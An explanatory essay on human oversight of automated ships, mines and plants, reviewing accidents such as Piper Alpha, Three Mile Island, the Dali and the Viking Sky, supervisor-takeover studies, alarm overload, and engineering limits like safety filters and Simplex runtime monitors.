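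Neither the bulldozers nor the operator in the trailer could detect the excavator. It lacked the bulldozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other location system. An earth bank should have separated the machines, but that slot had none. After the meal break, the excavator driver had discussed the rest of the shift with the operators. He came away believing that all the bulldozers had moved south, because nobody went through where each one was working. A supervised trainee was controlling the fleet, and at the moment of impact the trailer's main screens showed a different bulldozer, which had stopped and needed attention.

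The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then hit it several more times while driving towards its programmed coordinates. It stopped after 14 seconds because its software had a rule for slipping tracks. The software had no way of recognising an excavator with a man inside. He was not injured, but the collision wrecked his ladder and he needed help to get down.

Before the collision, the mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but managers rejected it as not reasonably practicable. The mine has since fitted a system that stops any bulldozer that comes within 20 metres of the excavator. A person can override the stop for 30 seconds to recover a bulldozer, and workers who enter the area carry a device that halts every bulldozer within 400 metres. The regulator's preliminary assessment had found no material breach of the law, so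 the mine could apparently meet its legal duties even though its bulldozers could not detect a manned excavator.

The mine started with one such bulldozer in 2015 and had four by 2018, but its risk assessment did not address whether the extra machines and movements called for more protection. The NSW Resources Regulator warned that people often assume existing safeguards are adequate when they know of no earlier incidents. This mistake is easy to make when a fleet grows by one machine at a time.

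### When protection waits for people, or people turn it down

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had pumps that could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. This was ordinary automation with authority to do one useful thing. On the evening of 6 July 1988, the diesel pumps were on manual because divers had been in the water. The crew did this to keep the pumps from sucking divers into their intakes, even when the divers were working far away. An earlier safety audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were close by.

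That night workers started a condensate pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The diesel fire pumps were set to manual, so somebody had to reach them to start them, but fire and smoke blocked the way. The manual setting removed any chance that the pumps would save the platform, though Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, could not be sure that automatic pumps would have saved it, because the explosion may also have damaged the water system.

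During the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, staff on two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, also had to decide whether to shut down. They could see the flames. Both platforms were pumping oil into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha's, and the pressure helped force oil back towards the fire. A colleague urged Claymore's manager to stop production, but he held off and tried to reach the company ashore. Shutting down is expensive, and he did not know how badly Piper's pipes had broken. An automatic valve that closed when pipeline pressure fell would have done so regardless of the lost production, though it would sometimes have closed when nothing was wrong.

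At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, automatic emergency cooling started on time, but operators cut it back. On 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the flow of water to the second reactor's steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. About two minutes into the accident, the plant's fixed logic detected low pressure and automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced water into the reactor.

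The operators soon shut off one pump and throttled the flow from the other. A light on their panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had lost the electrical signal holding it open. They had no gauge for the water around the reactor core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank in which a cushion of steam regulates the pressure. That level was rising, and they cut the flow because they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, which would eliminate the cushion. But the level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank, while the system as a whole was losing water.

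Operators took more than two hours to block the leak, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also criticised their training, the control room and the industry's failure to pass on a lesson from an earlier incident. In 1977 operators at a similar plant in Ohio had throttled their emergency cooling pumps for the same reason. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had argued for clearer instructions, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

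Within days, the American nuclear regulator told plants of this design to leave the pumps on, in general, until they had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could still overrule the machine, but only after checking a measurement that would have exposed the mistake. This seems better than either banning overrides entirely or allowing them without restriction.

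The container ship Dali lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 because a loose wire caused a circuit breaker to open. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), spare equipment could have restored low-voltage power automatically in about 10 seconds, but the breakers were set to manual and the crew took 58 seconds to restore it. No regulation or company guidance specified which setting to use. The ship struck the bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. The automatic setting would have given the crew about 48 more seconds to recover the engine and steering, though it would not have prevented the blackout.

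Driverless trucks can depend on people in the same way. At the Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, an empty truck lost its grip in a sudden storm and slid into the path of a loaded one. The mine had a procedure for slowing the trucks in such weather, but BHP, the owner, had not applied it because the storm came too suddenly, the regulator said in ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines*. The trucks had the authority to keep driving at the same speed until people decided to slow the fleet, and nobody made that decision in time.

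### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The cruise ship Viking Sky nearly ran aground because its engines shut down automatically. On 23 March 2019 it was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm with 1,374 people aboard. Diesel generators powered its propellers, and each one was set to shut down if its oil pressure stayed critically low for four seconds, because an engine without oil can destroy itself. The shutdown followed a fixed rule and involved no AI or human approval. NSIA's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the official Norwegian investigation, describes what followed.

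The ship had sailed with one of its four generators out of service, which safety rules did not permit. The oil level in the tanks under the other three was too low, and as the ship rolled, their pumps sucked in air. Two generators stopped at 13:45. The crew restarted one of them 11 minutes later, but by 13:59 every generator had stopped and the ship had neither propulsion nor steering. It drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots, dragging both anchors.

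About 1,000 alarms registered in the first ten seconds. The ship's automatic blackout recovery needed a standby generator, and none was available. The crew had never practised this situation. The engineers eventually worked out that the engines needed oil, transferred some and reset the controls in the order the system required. After 39 minutes both propulsion motors were running, and the ship was within its own length of grounding. At its average drifting speed, it would have covered that distance in about two minutes. The first helicopter and tug arrived too late to have prevented a grounding.

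Stopping is safe only if the machine can wait for help without reaching something dangerous. As a rough condition:

D > v × T

D is the distance to the nearest danger in the direction of drift, v is the drifting speed, and T is the time people need to restore control. On the Viking Sky, v was about 4 knots and T was 39 minutes, or 0.65 hours, so the ship needed at least 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 nautical miles of clear water downwind. In mid-ocean it would have had hundreds of miles. For a truck parked on level ground, v is zero, so drift sets no limit on how long people can take to restore control.

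The Viking Sky's engines shouldn't necessarily have kept running, because running without oil might have wrecked their bearings and left the crew with nothing to restart. NSIA attributed the accident to the oil levels, and simulations suggested that full tanks would probably have prevented it. But an automatic shutdown can be the right choice at noon and very dangerous two hours later, even if the engine hasn't changed. A rule based only on oil pressure can't distinguish these situations. Better rules might slow the engine first, warn the bridge earlier or treat the last working generator differently from a spare. The Viking Sky's system did try to shift load off a struggling generator, but the other generators were also short of oil.

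The case against the automatic shutdown is stronger on the Dali. The blackout stopped a cooling pump, and the main engine then shut itself down because the water pressure was low. Protecting an engine normally justifies a short loss of power, but not a few hundred metres from a bridge. The NTSB found that the automatic shutdown, which met the standards in force when the ship was built, "endangered the vessel" by making it harder to manoeuvre. It recommended that the ship's manager ensure that similar engines in its fleet do not shut down automatically when water pressure is low.

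Other automatic actions on the Viking Sky also suited calmer conditions. The stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling, retracted when the ship's speed fell below 6 knots, so it rolled harder just after losing its first two generators. Later, the propellers kept coming out of the water, which could make the motors race and trip their overspeed protection. To prevent this, the chief engineer overruled the automation and controlled the motors manually, while an electrician stood by to reset any that tripped. Their actions helped to keep the ship off the rocks.

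Even a truck has to reach a standstill before it is safe. Its braking distance on a downhill road is approximately:

d = v² / (2g(μ − s))

Here v is the truck's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), μ measures the tyres' grip and s is the slope. On a dry road where μ is 0.5, a truck doing 40 km/h down a slope of one in ten (s = 0.1) needs about 16 metres to stop after the brakes engage. It needs about 63 metres if rain cuts μ to 0.2, and it can't stop at all if μ falls to 0.1. Stopping therefore works as a fallback in a mine only if the truck was already going slowly enough for the road. The truck must also stay stopped while people approach it.

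### Which way the accidents point

It is tempting to count these accidents as votes for machines or for people, but the changes that would probably have helped most point in several directions:

| Accident | Change that would probably have helped | Effect on the machine's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Comparing GPS with a truly independent position | None |
| Manawanui | Disengaging the autopilot at the first failed turn | Less |
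| Water cart collision | Keeping the truck off a road until signs are up | Less |
| Wilpinjong | Stopping the bulldozer automatically near an excavator | More |
| Piper Alpha | Leaving the fire pumps on automatic unless divers are near the intakes | More |
| Three Mile Island | Making operators check the water temperature before throttling the pumps | More |
| Viking Sky | Filling the oil tanks | None |
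| Dali | Restoring power automatically, and not shutting down the engine automatically | More over the breakers, less over the engine |

In the accidents where giving a machine more authority would have helped, it needed authority over only one narrow action, such as starting a pump or stopping a bulldozer. Engineers could work out beforehand what that action would do and when it might hurt someone. These accidents support automatic protection where its harmful side effects are known and small, which rules out starting a pump near a diver or stopping a ship's engine near a bridge. None of them supports giving a machine wider freedom to choose its own goals or routes.

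In several of the accidents, people were also wrong about the machine's state. The officers on the Royal Majesty thought it had a satellite fix, those on the Manawanui thought they were steering, and the operators in Western Australia thought the trucks couldn't move by themselves. All of them could have intervened, but another stop button would have done little for people who saw no reason to press it. A display that made the machine's state obvious would have been more useful, provided people could trust it.

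The Viking Sky's engineers had stopped trusting the sensors that measured oil levels in the generators' tanks. In the eight hours before noon on the day of the accident, about 200 alarms registered in the engine control room. Only four were for low oil in a generator's tank, and each cleared within a minute. The sensors could measure a column of water up to 15 metres high, but the oil was only about half a metre deep, so small errors mattered. When the electronic readings disagreed with measurements taken by hand, the crew and the maker's service engineers sometimes adjusted a setting until the two matched. This only hid the error, and the readings drifted apart again as soon as the oil level changed.

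Two programs that read the same faulty radar will agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Something close to this happened on the Royal Majesty, where two positions agreed because neither came from a satellite. The MASS Code allows software to supervise software, but if an owner wants one system to check another, the two need different sensors and different ways of failing.

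### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely write about an officer who took the helm in time. Suppose crews overrule a protective system 1,000 times and are right 980 times, and five of the 20 mistakes end in accidents. The official reports will then describe five overrides, all of them wrong, and a reader could easily conclude that people should never touch the controls. The reports also omit machines' successes, because no national agency investigates when an automatic shutdown in mid-ocean saves an engine and leaves only a repair bill.

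Some successful interventions do get recorded because they happened during accidents that went badly in other ways. On the Dali, the pilot reported the emergency about a minute after the ship lost power, and police stopped traffic onto the bridge. The last vehicles were clear 48 seconds before the ship struck. In Western Australia, one of the two operators got into the cab of a moving truck and took control. These examples show that people can intervene successfully within seconds, but there are too few of them to calculate a success rate.

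Systematic studies could help, but they came late to mining. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, a doctoral thesis by Pascoe (2020), was the first such evaluation, according to its catalogue entry. By then driverless trucks had been in commercial service for 12 years.

Choosing a cause also involves judgement. The naval court that investigated the Manawanui defined a direct cause as one without which the accident would not have happened, and a contributing factor as one that made it more likely. Under the first definition, an accident can have many direct causes. The Viking Sky would probably have been safe with fuller tanks, and probably also if it had stayed in harbour. Experts may disagree about which of these mattered more. In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority declined to endorse some of the investigators'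 conclusions and recommendations.

Hindsight makes these choices look easier than they were. Investigators know that the Manawanui's thrusters were working and that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was open. The people at the controls had to decide without knowing this, and a different fault might have produced the same readings. A fair test of an override is whether it was a good decision given all the situations that could have produced the evidence available at the time.

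Engineers could read the rule that shut down the Viking Sky's generators and predict when it would act. They may not be able to do that with newer software that learned its behaviour from data, so it could fail in ways unlike any of these accidents. Accidents also reveal little about deliberate attacks, in which somebody is looking for a way to make the system fail.

Owners could learn more from interventions that end well, but counting them isn't enough. If a remote operator turns a ship away from a tanker, the log will record a rescue by the operator even if the software was about to make the same turn. To find out whether the operator needed to step in, engineers would have to replay the ship's sensor data through the same version of the software and see what it would have done on its own.

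## Can a human supervisor step in soon enough?

A person who can override a machine still has to do so in time. The person must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the machine then needs time to respond. The intervention works only if these times add up to less than the time available:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_send + t_effect < t_available

Sign-off has to meet the same condition whenever delay is dangerous. A request for approval alerts the person to the problem, but they still need time to understand it. The MASS Code says operators should have "ample time" to take over, and this sum is one way to estimate how much time that is.

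### A ship, a truck and a tank

Suppose two ships are three nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 12 knots each. They close at a combined 24 knots, so they will meet in 7.5 minutes. Large ships turn slowly. If the turn has to begin while the ships are still a nautical mile apart, people have only 5 minutes to step in, the time it takes to close the first two miles.

An officer already on the bridge could manage that comfortably, but one resting in a cabin, as might happen on the Polaris ore carrier, might not. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 qualified masters about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The masters said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation. That would leave about two minutes to decide and give the order.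 But nine masters put the figure at five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. An owner who planned around the average would allow too little time for roughly one master in five.

These figures come from memory rather than measurement. The survey also suggests that an empty bridge would make the task harder, because an officer called to it would have the alarms but no handover from a junior officer. Of 37 masters asked about the most stressful emergencies they could recall, 27 found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective.

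A haul truck leaves far less time. At 40 km/h, about the speed of the truck that hit the water cart, it reaches an obstacle 50 metres ahead in 4.5 seconds. On the dry downhill road in the earlier braking example, it needs 16 of those metres to stop, which leaves a person about 3 seconds to press the stop button. A supervisor in an office would probably spend that time finding the right screen. On the same road in the rain, the truck needs 63 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even if someone pressed the button at once. To prevent this accident, people have to act earlier, by lowering the speed limit when the road gets wet.

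Suppose an agent has set the inflow to a storage tank slightly too high, so that the level rises by a centimetre a minute and the tank will overflow in an hour. In that time, an operator can compare two gauges, send someone to look at the tank, telephone an engineer and still close the inlet valve with time to spare. But a rise this slow is hard to notice, and the officers on the Royal Majesty missed a slow drift for about 33 hours. If the operator relies on an alarm that sounds when the level is five centimetres from the top, they have only five minutes to act.

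### Why people watch machines badly

In 1950 the psychologist Mackworth had people watch a clock whose hand occasionally skipped a second and note every skip. Their performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes, according to *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis on supervising ships from shore. Arholm also cites two later experiments in which people became less likely to detect a failure as the automation became more reliable, presumably because they had less reason to look for one.

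Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In a 1999 simulated flight task run by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with an automated aid did worse overall than people without one because they relied on it even when it failed. They did so despite being trained not to trust it completely. Experience may not help either. In 1994, Riley found that pilots showed more of this bias than students on a task unrelated to flying. In a small maritime experiment in 2018, Pazouki and colleagues introduced a failure that triggered no alarm, and all but one of the participants without specific training missed it.

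A supervisor who notices a failure may be out of practice at dealing with it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest. Operators therefore take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, and they do so after a long period with little practice. Suppose a ship's officer used to handle ten close encounters a week, and software now handles 99 in every 100. The officer will handle about one every ten weeks, usually one that was too difficult for the software.

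Bainbridge also pointed out that owners install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. This objection is strongest where the machine weighs many variables at once, as the agent at Yokkaichi does. An operator there can see that the butadiene is pure, but would struggle to tell whether a particular valve setting was best.

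### Takeovers in a simulator

In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues put 32 people in charge of simulated driverless passenger ferries crossing a canal in Trondheim, Norway. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Each ferry was 8.4 metres long, moved at 3 knots and could avoid one boat without help. In the test, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat that it could not avoid by itself. The supervisor had to notice this, press a button to take control and steer clear with a joystick.

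Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds between the start of the hazard and the collision. Some supervised one ferry in light traffic and others supervised three in heavy traffic, with or without a warning from the system. The table gives the share of takeovers that came before the collision.

| Ferries and traffic | Warning | With 20 seconds | With 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
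| One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% | 100% |

Everyone took over in time when they had a minute, but nobody did when they had 20 seconds, three ferries to watch and no warning. These percentages are rough. They are all multiples of 25, which suggests that each comes from only a few runs, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small. They also changed the traffic when they changed the number of ferries, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the difficulty came from having more ferries to watch.

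Even when supervisors took over before a collision, they sometimes did so too late to leave a comfortable margin. The researchers called a takeover adequate only if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres (the combined length of the two vessels) from each boat. In their statistical model, about 69 percent of takeovers met this standard when people had 60 seconds, and about 20 percent when they had 20. Ten runs ended in a collision before the supervisor took over, and three more ended in one afterwards. In the model, only 12 percent of the manual steering that followed a takeover was adequate, although the standard was demanding, since the supervisor had to have a plan and keep a safe distance from both boats.

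*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same experiment, so it adds detail rather than independent support. Navigators did no better than gamers, perhaps only because steering a small ferry with a joystick requires little seamanship. More surprisingly, people who had watched for 30 minutes performed almost as well as those who had watched for five, although they were more bored.

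This seems to conflict with Mackworth's result because half an hour in a laboratory is a mild test of vigilance. Volunteers know that the researchers have probably arranged for something to happen. An officer supervising an ocean passage may watch for weeks without needing to intervene, and has good reason to expect the next hour to be the same.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Much of the saving from moving crews ashore depends on each crew covering several ships. MUNIN, an early European research project on autonomous ships, suggested six ships per operator. As Arholm describes the plan, the operator would actively monitor each ship in turn for five minutes and then passively monitor all six for 30, so each ship would get five minutes of close attention an hour. The two ships in the earlier example could approach and collide during the other 55 minutes, so the plan relies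 heavily on alarms. MUNIN's report did not explain how the project chose or tested the number six.

Arholm had 13 people each supervise one, three or six simulated vessels. Those with three or six felt less aware of what was happening and reported a higher workload than those with one. Each group had only about four people, and they used the first version of an interface, so the results are better evidence against that interface than against any particular number of vessels per supervisor.

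Even with an excellent interface, two ships may need help at once. Suppose each of six ships needs the operator's full attention for 2 percent of the time, or about half an hour a day, and that their problems are independent. While the operator is dealing with one ship, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help at that moment is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.10

With three ships instead of six, the chance is about 4 percent. But problems at sea are often not independent. A fog bank, a failed satellite link or a faulty software update could affect all six ships at once. At the Wilpinjong mine, the main screens had switched to a stopped bulldozer when another one hit the excavator.

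In the Norwegian shore-control design, according to Krogness, another remote crew takes over responsibility if several ships have trouble at the same time. This is sensible, but the second crew has to understand the situation from the beginning, which uses up some of the time available. The owner also has to keep that crew free, because neighbouring crews will be busy too if fog is troubling every ship along a coast.

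### When alarms stop helping

A supervisor of several machines relies on alarms to know where to look, and ships already produce too many of them. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, collected data from 11 vessels over about 2,000 days of operation. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports that alarms on one cruise ship peaked at about 2,600 a day, or one every 33 seconds. Industries on land try to stay below 30 an hour, and fewer than half the ships met that target. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that most of the alarms had little operational value, and that they disturbed the crew's rest and encouraged risky workarounds.

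An earlier Lloyd's Register study of 15 ships, which Marine Link also covered, recorded peaks of 74 alarms an hour on the bridge, at times when officers needed to concentrate. If an officer takes 20 seconds to read and acknowledge each alarm, they take up about 25 minutes of that hour. In some engine rooms the daily peak was 22,500 alarms, or about one every four seconds, which is too many for anyone to read.

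Moving the crew ashore could multiply these numbers. If six ships each sent 30 alarms an hour, each ship would meet the target, but an operator overseeing all six would get an alarm every 20 seconds. The centre would have to filter the alarms, and an engineer would have to decide which ones the operator never sees.

### Do explanations help?

Supervisors often spend much of the available time understanding the situation, so designers have tried to make software show its reasoning. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. They varied how much the display revealed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The navigators understood the situation better when the display revealed more, and their mental workload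 did not increase. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system was going to do.

An explanation therefore improves understanding but takes time. It is worth the delay for the operator of the slowly filling tank, but not for the supervisor of the truck. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with time-critical uses.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried shorter explanations. Their software scores each possible manoeuvre on several objectives, such as collision risk, compliance with COLREG and deviation from the planned course, and proposes the one with the best total score. It then compares this proposal with an alternative the navigator might have expected, such as slowing down, and displays the objective on which the proposal is most clearly better. It might show that the proposed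 turn would keep the ship farther from the other vessel.

Four experienced officers used these explanations to decide whether to accept or decline proposed manoeuvres. The explanations helped them understand the system and were especially valuable in encounters with several vessels, but could increase their workload. The researchers suggest providing the explanations on demand or only in some situations.

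A test with four people can only be exploratory. A more basic limitation is that the displayed explanation always favours the software's choice, because it leaves out any objective on which the alternative did better. An officer deciding whether to reject a manoeuvre also needs to see its main disadvantage. The simulated system also had perfect data on the positions of other vessels. A real system could fail to detect a fishing boat and still display a clear and convincing explanation for turning towards it.

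It matters whether an explanation helps people judge the machine or only makes them more likely to agree with it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for a simplified ship-collision task. People who were told beforehand which features the aid took into account followed its advice more and performed better. That is a good result if the aid is usually right, but it does not show that they would have caught more of its mistakes.

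Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) give a related warning for plants in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They found that showing people what automation is doing may help a great deal when the automation controls individual components of a complex system, but they caution against assuming that this also works for automation that behaves more like an agent. It is easier to show that a controller has closed a valve than to show why an agent has chosen a new setpoint for an entire column.

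### The case for keeping a supervisor

Many researchers who know these results still want people to supervise machines, because they think better design can prevent many of the failures. Stig Ole Johnsen, who co-edited a 2026 book on the subject, says in The Maritime Executive's *Book Review* that autonomous systems become safer "when we understand the work operators actually have to perform" and design the technology around it. The ferry experiment gives this view some support. When people supervising three ferries had 20 seconds to step in, a warning raised the success rate from zero to 75 percent. When they had 60 seconds, everyone succeeded even without a warning.

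Earlier warnings are probably the most valuable improvement, but they are less reliable. If another ship travelling at 12 knots alters course by five degrees, it will be about a sixth of a mile from its predicted position after ten minutes and half a mile away after 30. A collision predicted half an hour ahead may therefore never happen. Software that warned of every possible collision that early would add to the already excessive number of alarms, so designers have to trade earlier warnings against more false ones.

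Drills can replace some of the practice that automation takes away. Kei warns that crews' skills and training have not kept up with the technology. In a simulator, an officer who now handles one difficult encounter every ten weeks could handle ten in an afternoon. But the drill has to include working out what is wrong. The officers on the Manawanui had a drill for thruster failure that would have saved the ship, but they did not carry it out. A useful exercise would start with a ship that doesn't turn and leave the crew to find out why.

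Owners can also limit each operator's workload, preferably based on traffic rather than a fixed number of ships. One operator might reasonably watch six ships in mid-ocean but only one in a crowded strait. In the Norwegian design that Krogness describes, the screens switch to a full view of a ship when it runs into difficulty, which should help the operator concentrate on it. The full view doesn't help the operator watch the other five, so the owner would need a rule about who watches them in the meantime.

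The other reply is that most decisions allow more time than the truck's. A plant may take hours to drift out of its normal range, and a master can study a voyage plan before sailing. Even emergencies at sea often leave some time. Masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues had an average of 10.3 minutes in their most recent emergency and needed 3.2. In their most stressful one, they had 8.1 minutes and needed 3.1. These margins are encouraging, but in each case an officer on the bridge had already noticed the problem and called for help. Without that officer, the software must detect the problem, and the margin depends on how early it does.

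### Which decisions sign-off can protect

Human sign-off is most useful for decisions that can safely wait, such as restarting a plant after a shutdown, leaving harbour, raising the speed limit for a fleet of trucks or changing a controller's settings. The supervisor can take an hour to decide, and if nobody answers, the plant stays off and the ship stays in port. These decisions are also rare enough for someone to consider each one properly.

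The supervisor also needs a way to find out what the agent may have missed. An operator who is asked to approve a higher tank level can do this by checking a second gauge. Looking only at the agent's own reading adds very little, however long the operator spends on it.

Requiring human approval doesn't make a decision safer when waiting is itself dangerous. A truck that needed permission to brake would hit the obstacle, and a relief valve that needed permission to open might let the tank burst. An override isn't much better, because the person has the same few seconds to act. People have to exercise control beforehand, by setting the truck's speed or the pressure at which the valve opens.

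The two ships closing at 24 knots fall in between. The software could propose a turn when they are three miles apart, give the operator five minutes to change it, and make the turn at one mile if nobody had answered. This is step 6 of the ten-step scale. It gives a person the chance to improve the decision without making the ship's safety depend on a reply. But a bad turn would also go ahead if nobody answered, so the owner needs good evidence that the software's turns are sound.

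Sign-off also can't help when the software fails to propose an action, such as a turn to avoid a fishing boat it hasn't detected. Only a separate source of information, such as a second radar with its own alarm, could prompt the operator to step in.

An owner who relies on operators' sign-off can test it by slipping bad proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators reject. If they reject all 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent, by the arithmetic used earlier for clean records. If they approve 10 of the 30, sign-off stops only about two-thirds of bad proposals, and the owner needs another safeguard to stop the rest.

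## How can engineering limit what an agent is able to do?

Engineers can guard against an inattentive supervisor by letting the agent act freely only within limits it cannot change. Sharma and Pursiainen note that human oversight under the EU's AI Act can include built-in limits that a high-risk system cannot override. In a plant, these limits usually have several layers. The inner layers adjust the agent's commands, perhaps many times an hour, while the outermost layer shuts the process down, which should almost never be necessary.

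### Limits on each command

The simplest layer checks each command before it reaches the equipment. Suppose an agent chooses the temperature setpoint of the reactor described earlier, which normally runs at 80 degrees. Engineers could accept any setpoint from 76 to 84 degrees, replace anything outside that range with the nearest permitted value, and limit the rate of change to half a degree every five minutes. Moving from one end of the range to the other would take 80 minutes, which gives operators time to notice.

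These limits belong in the plant's own controller, where the agent can't rewrite them. If they were part of the agent's software, a fault that produced a bad setpoint might also disable them. The agent at Yokkaichi works within fixed limits of this kind.

Engineers can also prevent the agent from controlling the valves directly. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated industrial process. A learned agent searched for good operating parameters, and a conventional controller used them to run the process. Gu reports that the combination performed as well as the best learned agent and was as reliable as the conventional controller. This is only one simulation, but the arrangement is attractive because engineers have long experience of analysing conventional control loops.

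A fixed limit does not change with the state of the plant. An inflow of four cubic metres a minute is harmless when a tank is half empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. A cap low enough for the full tank would waste capacity the rest of the time. An interlock can close the inlet valve when the level reaches, say, 4.8 metres, whatever the agent has commanded. But it does nothing below that level, and closing the valve abruptly may disrupt equipment upstream.

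### A limit that tightens near the edge

A control barrier function gives a smoother limit. Engineers describe the safe region with a function h(x), where x is the state of the plant. The plant is safe while h(x) ≥ 0. For a tank with a maximum level of 5 metres, h can simply be the remaining margin, 5 minus the level. The agent's commands must then satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left, so it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

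Suppose the tank has an area of 10 square metres and a level of 4.5 metres, 2 cubic metres flow out each minute, and α is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 0.5 metres, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres a minute. Over 10 square metres, that is half a cubic metre a minute more than the outflow:

maximum inflow = 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 m³/min

Software called a safety filter applies the condition to each command. If the agent asks for 2.2 cubic metres a minute, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it asks for 4, the filter reduces the inflow to 2.5. The limit tightens as the tank fills:

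| Level | Margin | Highest inflow the agent may command |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m³/min |
| 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 3.0 m³/min |
| 4.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m³/min |
| 4.9 m | 0.1 m | 2.1 m³/min |
| 5.0 m | 0 | 2.0 m³/min |

Even if the agent always asked for the maximum, the margin after t minutes would be 0.5e^(−0.1t) metres, or 18 centimetres after ten minutes and 2.5 centimetres after thirty. In theory it never reaches zero, but real controllers act at intervals and real sensors have errors, so engineers should set the maximum level below the tank's rim. A larger α would let the agent fill the tank faster near the top, but only makes sense if the valve can close quickly enough.

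In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested safety filters on a simulation of four connected tanks. They added heavy noise to a conventional controller's commands, and without a filter 49 percent of control steps broke a safety limit. With their filter, no steps did in 100 runs. Their filter had learned its rules by trial and error, but one calculated from a model of the tanks also prevented every violation.

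The two filters differed in two other simulated tasks. Under the heaviest noise, the model-based filter could find no command that satisfied all its limits, while the learned filter still prevented every violation. A plant therefore needs a predefined response for when its filter finds no acceptable command. The results also don't prove the learned filter safe, because 100 runs without a violation can't rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. Yin and colleagues offer a mathematical test that could prove a learned filter safe, but it requires a model of the process, which the learned filter was meant to do without.

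### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, a well-known form of runtime assurance, can replace the agent, whereas a filter only corrects its commands. A monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simple one that engineers have analysed thoroughly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's "operational authority" to times when the assumptions behind its safety hold.

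The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still rescue the system. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) with a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They estimated the range of angles and speeds from which the simple controller could restore balance. They turned this range into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the range. When the index reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the neural network. The network regains control only after the index falls below 0.1, because the two controllers might alternate rapidly if there were a single threshold. In a test, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the simple controller recovered it.

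The same researchers built a small rover that drove itself along a corridor. Its neural network ran in an isolated part of the computer and had no direct connection to the motors, so it could only propose a speed. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still completed the course within the caps. However, the network and the monitor relied on the same laser distance sensor, so a fault there could have given both wrong readings.

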